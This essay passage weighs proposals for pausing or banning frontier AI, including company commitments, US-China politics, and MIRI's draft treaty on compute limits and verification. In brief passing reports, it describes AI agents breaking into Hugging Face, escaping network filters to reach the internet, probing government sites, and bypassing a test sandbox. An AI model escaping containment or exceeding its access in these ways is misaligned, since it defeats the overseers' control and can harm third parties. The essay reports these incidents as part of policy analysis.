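Three years later, AI companies had made several promises of the kind Bensinger and Manheim had discussed. Anthropic had promised in 2023 to pause scaling whenever it could not keep up with its own safety procedures, but it dropped this commitment in February 2026. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company argued that some of its commitments made sense only if other companies matched them. Otherwise it might fall behind, which it thought would be bad for safety. Anthropic did not weaken any existing safeguards. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, an Anthropic insider giving personal views pointed out that the company could always revise the policy and had warned that it might if competitors made no similar commitments. Yudkowsky, quoted by a commenter in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, said he would probably feel betrayed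 if he had ever believed in the policy even slightly.

Bensinger was 75 percent confident that a company is not secretly breaking its word. Anthropic's reversal shows a different weakness of voluntary commitments, which is that a company under competitive pressure can openly withdraw them.

In Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published on 4 June, Marina Favaro and Jack Clark described how AI was speeding up the company's research and might eventually build its own successors. They thought the world should have "the option to slow or temporarily pause" frontier AI development, and said Anthropic would research the verification systems needed for that option. If such systems existed, they expected the company would slow down or pause, provided the other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same.

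Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic was urging an industrywide pause. Goldstein (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*, described the text as a call for AI arms control. ControlAI, which campaigns for an international ban on superintelligence, rejected the first reading in *Anthropic did not call for a pause on AI*, noting that Clark had told CNN, "We're going to keep building it." ControlAI is right that Anthropic did not commit itself to stopping. Anthropic said what it expected to do if verification systems existed, and they do not yet. ControlAI also claimed that the wording was deliberately vague in order to please opposing audiences, but motives are harder to establish than what the text says.

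Anthropic's option to slow down and Bensinger's monitored clusters would both prepare the means of stopping before anyone decides to stop. But Anthropic has a temporary pause in mind, while Bensinger wants the clusters as a step toward an indefinite prohibition. They also disagree about a company pausing alone. Favaro and Clark wrote that one laboratory could pause immediately, but that this would mainly change which one leads and could make everyone less safe if the least cautious developers caught up. Manheim had made nearly the same argument in 2023, and Bensinger rejected it.

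Some people in the field moved closer to Bensinger's position that summer, after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. The AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving argued that frontier laboratories were not in a prisoner's dilemma, because the situation was so dangerous that each had reason to stop even if the others did not. Zvi Mowshowitz quoted this in *The Pacing of the Frontier* and did not yet agree, but was much less confident than he had been two weeks before. More than 1,200 employees of AI companies signed a petition called "Pacing the Frontier". They urged the US government to back an international framework that could slow development, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). They asked for the ability to slow down later, not for an immediate pause.

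OpenAI disclosed in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, that it had paused reinforcement learning, or training by reward, for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. It used the time to secure its research environments and extend its monitoring. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run remained on hold while it looked for more evidence of alignment in smaller runs. According to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), Anthropic said that its own safeguards prevented the misbehaviour that might require such a pause. Axios added that neither company was stopping.

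A second pause followed in September, after an agent in training found a gap in OpenAI's network filters and reached the public internet. OpenAI stopped that run, then paused all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models until it had confirmed that the gap was fixed and tested the system further (IANS, *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models*, 2026). It ended the pause on 1 October. The company expected to have to "hit pause" again (Condon, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, 2026).

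These episodes support Bensinger's view that companies will sometimes stop without a law, even when stopping hurts them. But OpenAI was repairing particular faults, and it decided for itself when to resume. It had the same discretion under its earlier promise. In a letter that August, Senator Bernie Sanders reminded the company that in 2025 it had promised to halt development if a model's capabilities reached a "critical" threshold, and to wait until strong safeguards were in place. OpenAI had just determined that its Astra model might have reached that threshold in cybersecurity. It restricted work on Astra but, as Mowshowitz noted, had no interest in an extended pause. Bensinger had told Manheim that he trusted clear and concrete commitments, but not ones that were very vague or clearly insufficient.

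Bensinger had also written that the value of a delay depends on whether the world uses it to put an enforced pause in place. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reported that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called in September for mandatory safety rules as well as voluntary slowdowns. His call gave governments an opportunity to act. But Bensinger had wanted the United States to lead the alliance for a prohibition. Later that month, around the time of the second pause, President Donald Trump told reporters that the country would not be "putting on brakes", according to Condon.

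## Feasibility, China and the argument for racing

The most common objection to a halt is that governments will never agree to one, and Trump's refusal to slow AI development supports this objection.

### Political support

Bensinger does not deny that support is missing, and to build it he advises speaking openly before compromising. He also sees a use for small steps. In *Comments on Manheim's "What's in a Pause?"* he wrote that modest measures grow into sufficient ones largely because individuals keep discussing what they think is necessary, even when it is outside the Overton window.

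This is good advice if many people privately favour a halt and stay silent because they think they are alone, but it gives no estimate of how many do. Someone who advocates an extreme policy may also lose influence over moderate ones, as jacquesthibs feared in 2023. Since then the range of respectable opinion has clearly widened. Executives linked to Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceX have urged a slowdown, while the heads of Nvidia and Meta want to continue at full speed, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (2026). But the agreement that several top executives signed with Trump in September dealt mainly with self-regulation.

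The UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, went further at a summit in Barbados on 23 November 2026, where he urged governments to set up, within a year, a multilateral framework with independent oversight for managing AI risks. The next day he told the Security Council that countries need common methods to evaluate and verify the risks of frontier AI (Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI*, 2026). A halt would need such methods too, but Guterres did not call for a halt. Participants in Barbados also wanted poorer countries to have more computing power through shared regional pools of GPUs (Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide*, 2026).

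Public worry about AI is also weak evidence of support for a halt. The historian Niall Ferguson (2026) noted growing unease about AI in the United States but linked it to consequences such as unemployment. Someone who fears for their job may want retraining or taxes on AI companies without wanting governments to stop the research for decades.

### The argument for racing

Aschenbrenner thinks governments will want superintelligence more once they understand it. In *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness* (2024), he predicts that superintelligence would compress a century of military progress into less than a decade. He compares this to the 1991 Gulf War, in which a coalition with a 20-to-30-year technological lead crushed the world's fourth-largest army in a 100-hour ground war. He thinks a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be just as decisive,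 perhaps even against a country with nuclear weapons.

He therefore calls a safety treaty "fanciful". Governments that fear AI will also see that a country a few months behind might never catch up. Each would have a strong incentive to break out of the treaty and would fear that the others were about to. He wants the United States and its allies to gain a comfortable lead instead. A two-year lead would let them delay for six months at a critical point to make their systems safer, while a two-month lead would force them to race. Later they would offer other countries peaceful uses of the technology in return for accepting limits, as the United States did with nuclear energy.

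Bensinger answered that Aschenbrenner had misjudged what a country would gain by building superintelligence first. If nobody can control it, he argued, that country gains no advantage and dies with everyone else. A commenter on his reply thought the prospects for a treaty depended on whether the US and Chinese governments saw AGI as uncontrollable or merely powerful, and would be very bright if both came to see it as uncontrollable.

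A simple calculation, with invented numbers, shows how much this belief matters. Suppose a government thinks it has a chance c of keeping control of a superintelligence. Compared with a world in which nobody builds one, winning is worth V to it and losing control costs it D. If its rival has stopped, the government gains by building only if

cV > (1 − c)D.

If a government considers extinction nine times as bad as victory is good, breaking a mutual halt makes sense only if the chance of victory rather than extinction exceeds 90%. A government that accepted Bensinger's premises would not expect those odds, so it would keep to the halt. But if its rival is building anyway, a government that stops still faces much the same risk of extinction and also gives up its chance of winning. So his argument makes mutual restraint stable only if each side knows that the other shares its fear, or can check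 that the other has stopped.

The argument also applies only to systems that nobody can control. Weaker AI already has military uses, and Guterres told the Security Council that current wars have become proving grounds for AI-enabled targeting. A government could race for those advantages while intending to stop before it builds a system that nobody can control.

Even if AGI were controllable, the winner of the race would have to decide how to use its lead. In *'Winning' AI Arms Races*, the essayist Gwern Branwen asks what the United States would do in the year or so before China caught up. It could sabotage Chinese projects, bomb them, share the technology or simply enjoy faster growth. He wants advocates of racing to say which they expect, and why anyone would carry it out. Aschenbrenner's offer of peaceful technology is a partial answer, but it assumes that the lead gives the United States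 enough power to impose terms. *Against racing to AGI* questions that assumption because the winner may not be able to dominate the losers completely.

### Two difficult plans

A commenter on Bensinger's 2024 reply thought it "wildly improbable" that anyone could persuade all the important parties that doom is likely. The commenter wrote that plans that begin by getting everyone to agree are mostly terrible, and that making institutions somewhat more sensitive to risk seemed less hopeless.

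Bensinger replied that Aschenbrenner's plan is much harder than a ban. It needs major scientific breakthroughs within a few years, in a field whose slow progress has surprised forecasters. It also needs a huge government bureaucracy to act with great precision, even though many of its staff will have mistaken beliefs about AGI. He compared this to solving a thirty-digit combination lock. The plan could fail even if officials did everything right, for instance if superintelligence required far less computing power than expected and the United States could not monopolise it. A ban only needs governments to lean hard toward "no" on a yes-or-no question. He wrote that governments often ban things and copy one another's laws in areas far less dangerous than AGI.

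He also pointed out that Aschenbrenner's plan requires the US chain of command to understand how lethal the technology is. This is a good answer to the complaint about universal agreement, since both plans require persuading Washington first, though Bensinger's also requires persuading Beijing.

He is also right that a ban leaves more room for error. If governments set the limit too low, people lose some of the benefits of AI, but if they misjudge whether a superintelligence is aligned, everyone may die. Whether to adopt a ban is a yes-or-no question, but officials would then have to decide which research it covers and revise the limits as methods improve.

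They would also have to keep the agreement in force. The same commenter warned that even a small breakdown in international resolve could quickly lead to catastrophe. If an agreement had a 3 percent chance of collapsing each year, its chance of lasting thirty years would be 0.97^30, or about 40 percent, compared with about 74 percent if the annual risk were 1 percent. Bensinger's proposal would have to work adequately for decades, rather than almost perfectly for a few years as Aschenbrenner's would.

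### Precedents for restraint

A commenter on Bensinger's reply to Manheim asked whether anyone in the past 150 years had successfully paused a technology even 1 percent as useful as a nuclear weapon. The commenter thought the usual examples of paused technologies had good substitutes or were not very tempting. For instance, nuclear power has cheaper alternatives, and armies prefer nuclear bombs to nerve gas.

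Another user pointed to a list of technologies that societies had held back. One was vaccine challenge trials, in which researchers deliberately infect volunteers to get results sooner. Their value was listed as one to ten trillion dollars, which the user said was substantially more than the combined market value of the three big AI laboratories. The first commenter replied that a vaccine company cannot collect most of that value, and that a country without challenge trials does not risk being overthrown by one that has them. Geoengineering was also on the list, but the commenter expected governments to use it eventually as the climate worsened.

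The commenter was right that none of these cases involved giving up a decisive military advantage. Bensinger's own examples were the Asilomar restrictions and countries that had banned "dangerous-but-profitable inventions" without secretly pursuing them. The Biological Weapons Convention is a closer parallel, but it is less reassuring because the Soviet Union signed it in 1972 and then ran a large secret weapons programme.

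Arms control offers better precedents for inspection. Under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987, the United States and the Soviet Union destroyed a whole class of missiles and let each other's inspectors verify the destruction. But both kept thousands of other nuclear weapons, and the treaty ended in 2019 after the United States withdrew.

The commenter conceded that evidence that using the weapon would destroy the planet would change the situation. Another user asked how anyone could get such evidence about AI without a catastrophe. Bensinger's case thus depends on persuading governments, by argument or by failures of weaker systems, that this technology would not be useful to them, a claim that no earlier ban on a major weapon had to rest on.

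### What China wants

In 2024 Bensinger wrote that the Chinese Communist Party's appetite for AGI seemed "remarkably small". He expected its leaders to be more worried that a race would leave them behind or endanger their regime and their lives than excited by the opportunity. Aschenbrenner expected the Party to "wake up" to AGI and become a formidable rival. He thought China could make adequate chips, build power plants faster than the United States and steal American algorithms. He allowed that the Party might see AI as a threat and stifle it, but he would not count on that.

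China's official plans largely support Bensinger's account of what the state was seeking. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* pointed out in May 2026 that China's main AI strategy, the AI+ Initiative, mentions neither AGI nor superintelligence. It aims to spread AI through industry, boost the economy and ease demographic problems. The Five-Year Plan released in March 2026 does mention exploring "development paths" for general AI, but cautiously. The government also had not moved to centralise computing power, which a serious state effort to build AGI would require.

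Chinese companies are more ambitious. The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba have said they want to build AGI, and DeepSeek's R1 model convinced some American officials in January 2025 that the race was close. But their resources were much smaller. Transformer put Zhipu's fundraising at about $2 billion, while Microsoft alone had invested $13 billion in OpenAI. In August 2026 Moonshot's Kimi K3 bypassed a testing sandbox at Britain's AI Security Institute. By November, Zhipu wanted its next model to be "fully self-training", according to jacquesthibs (2026) in *Trump on superintelligence*. He had the impression that Chinese companies were starting to take AGI seriously, but not superintelligence. China could therefore matter in a race even without a state programme to win it, and a halt would work only if Beijing restrained its companies.

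Chinese officials also take loss of control seriously. A safety framework issued under China's cyberspace regulator in September 2024 warned that future AI might copy itself, seek power and compete with humans for control. The 2025 version added the possibility of a sudden leap in intelligence. In July 2026 Xi Jinping called for AI to always remain under human control, according to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026). In November *Qiushi*, the Party's theoretical journal, warned that an intelligence explosion, or runaway self-improvement, could threaten human survival. But jacquesthibs noted that the article did not call for slowing down and that some may read it as the journal's own view.

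Beijing has also dismissed American calls to slow development (Rao, *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development*, 2026). Its state security minister, Chen Yixin, has warned that AI could endanger political security, which resembles Bensinger's prediction that Beijing would fear for its regime. But according to Business Standard's *China intelligence chief warns AI could threaten political stability* (2026), Chen was concerned about hostile uses of AI and saw advanced American models as a danger to China's infrastructure. That fear might lead China to seek a treaty or to build better models of its own.

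In September 2026 Trump and Xi agreed to a dialogue on superintelligence and a channel for reporting AI incidents (Stan, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, 2026). In November Trump rejected global AI regulation while Xi called for cooperation on safety (Euronews, *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*, 2026). But a day after meeting Xi, Trump said that they would do "joint guardrails". This record undermines the assumption that China makes negotiation pointless, since Washington has opposed international rules more openly than Beijing. It gives no sign that Beijing would accept a halt, and Bensinger's description of a small appetite fits the Chinese state's plans better than it fits China as a whole.

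### Verification and breakout

Whether breakout is "too easy" depends on how long the violator would need and how soon others would notice. MIRI's Technical Governance Team examined both questions in a draft agreement, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). Bensinger is not an author, but the team thanked him and others for feedback, noting that the people thanked do not necessarily endorse its views.

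The United States and China would lead the agreement and at first be the only members of its governing council. Under the draft, developers would need approval for any training run that uses more than 10^22 arithmetic operations, and no run could exceed 10^24. That ceiling is lower than the roughly 4 × 10^24 used to train DeepSeek-R1, though people could keep using existing models.

To enforce the limit, inspectors must know where the chips are. Governments could track new chips more easily than existing ones because only a handful of companies are involved in producing them. MIRI's *Summary* of the draft explains that Nvidia designs most AI chips and TSMC makes them on machines that only ASML produces. Yudkowsky once thought that buying significant time would take cooperation on the scale of the Second World War. He became somewhat more hopeful when the researcher Carl Shulman pointed out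 that there was only one supply chain for these chips.

Existing chips are harder to find. Intelligence agencies would have to search for them using sales records, electricity use and whistleblowers. Anyone with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 chips (worth about $500,000 in 2025) would have to move their chips to monitored facilities. If each chip performed 10^15 useful operations per second, a hidden cluster of 16 would take about two years to reach the ceiling.

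But the number of operations needed for a given capability has been falling by a factor of about three each year. After five years at that rate, a run that once took 10^26 operations would take about 4 × 10^23, which is under the ceiling. Scher and colleagues therefore also restrict research into more efficient training. They think verification is practical because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the relevant skills, and inspectors could interview them. This is the least developed part of the plan. When a LessWrong user asked about it, a member of the team admitted they did not yet have good answers about the details.

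These measures are meant to catch secret violations, but an open one could move much faster. Suppose a government expelled the inspectors from a site with 100,000 H100s. At the same speed per chip, it could finish a training run of 5 × 10^26 operations, about the size of the largest in 2025, in roughly two months. One such run might not produce superintelligence, but other countries would have little time to respond. They could impose sanctions and, as a last resort, attack the facility, so the draft keeps a version of the airstrike clause in the TIME op-ed.

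Scher and colleagues acknowledge the concern that their plan leaves breakout times too short. Destroying the chips and the factories could lengthen them to a decade or more, but people would lose much of the AI they use today. They chose to keep the chips and rely on inspection and political resolve. Aschenbrenner's objection is therefore strong against their plan. It would be weaker against a harsher halt, but governments would find that even harder to accept.

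Some critics want a verified agreement with a different aim. Daniel Kokotajlo and his colleagues propose a deal between the United States and China that bans runaway intelligence explosions but allows superintelligence around 2040, after a decade of cautious alignment work (80,000 Hours, *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, 2026). A supporter of this plan objected on LessWrong that MIRI's research ban would slow alignment work, because such work benefits from experiments on more capable models, and reported that long halts often break down in war games.

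Another critic asked why any superpower would sign. The Soviet Union had refused to put atomic weapons under a UN body after the Second World War. A country leaving MIRI's agreement would have to give a year's notice while the others made sure it could not pursue superintelligence. A team member replied that the draft assumes leaders who already fear superintelligence, and that countries outside the agreement would lose access to chips or risk having their AI projects disrupted. This explains why a government with that fear might join, but not how governments would come to fear superintelligence enough to sign.

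Scher and colleagues write that the political will does not yet exist. MIRI answers that political will for many policies is missing until it suddenly appears, and that a crisis or near miss could create it here. In the meantime, it suggests that the United States and China start with joint commitments and domestic tracking of chips, then open secure channels between officials, and only later negotiate limits on training. The incident channel that Trump and Xi agreed on resembles one of these early steps, but neither leader has proposed a limit on training.
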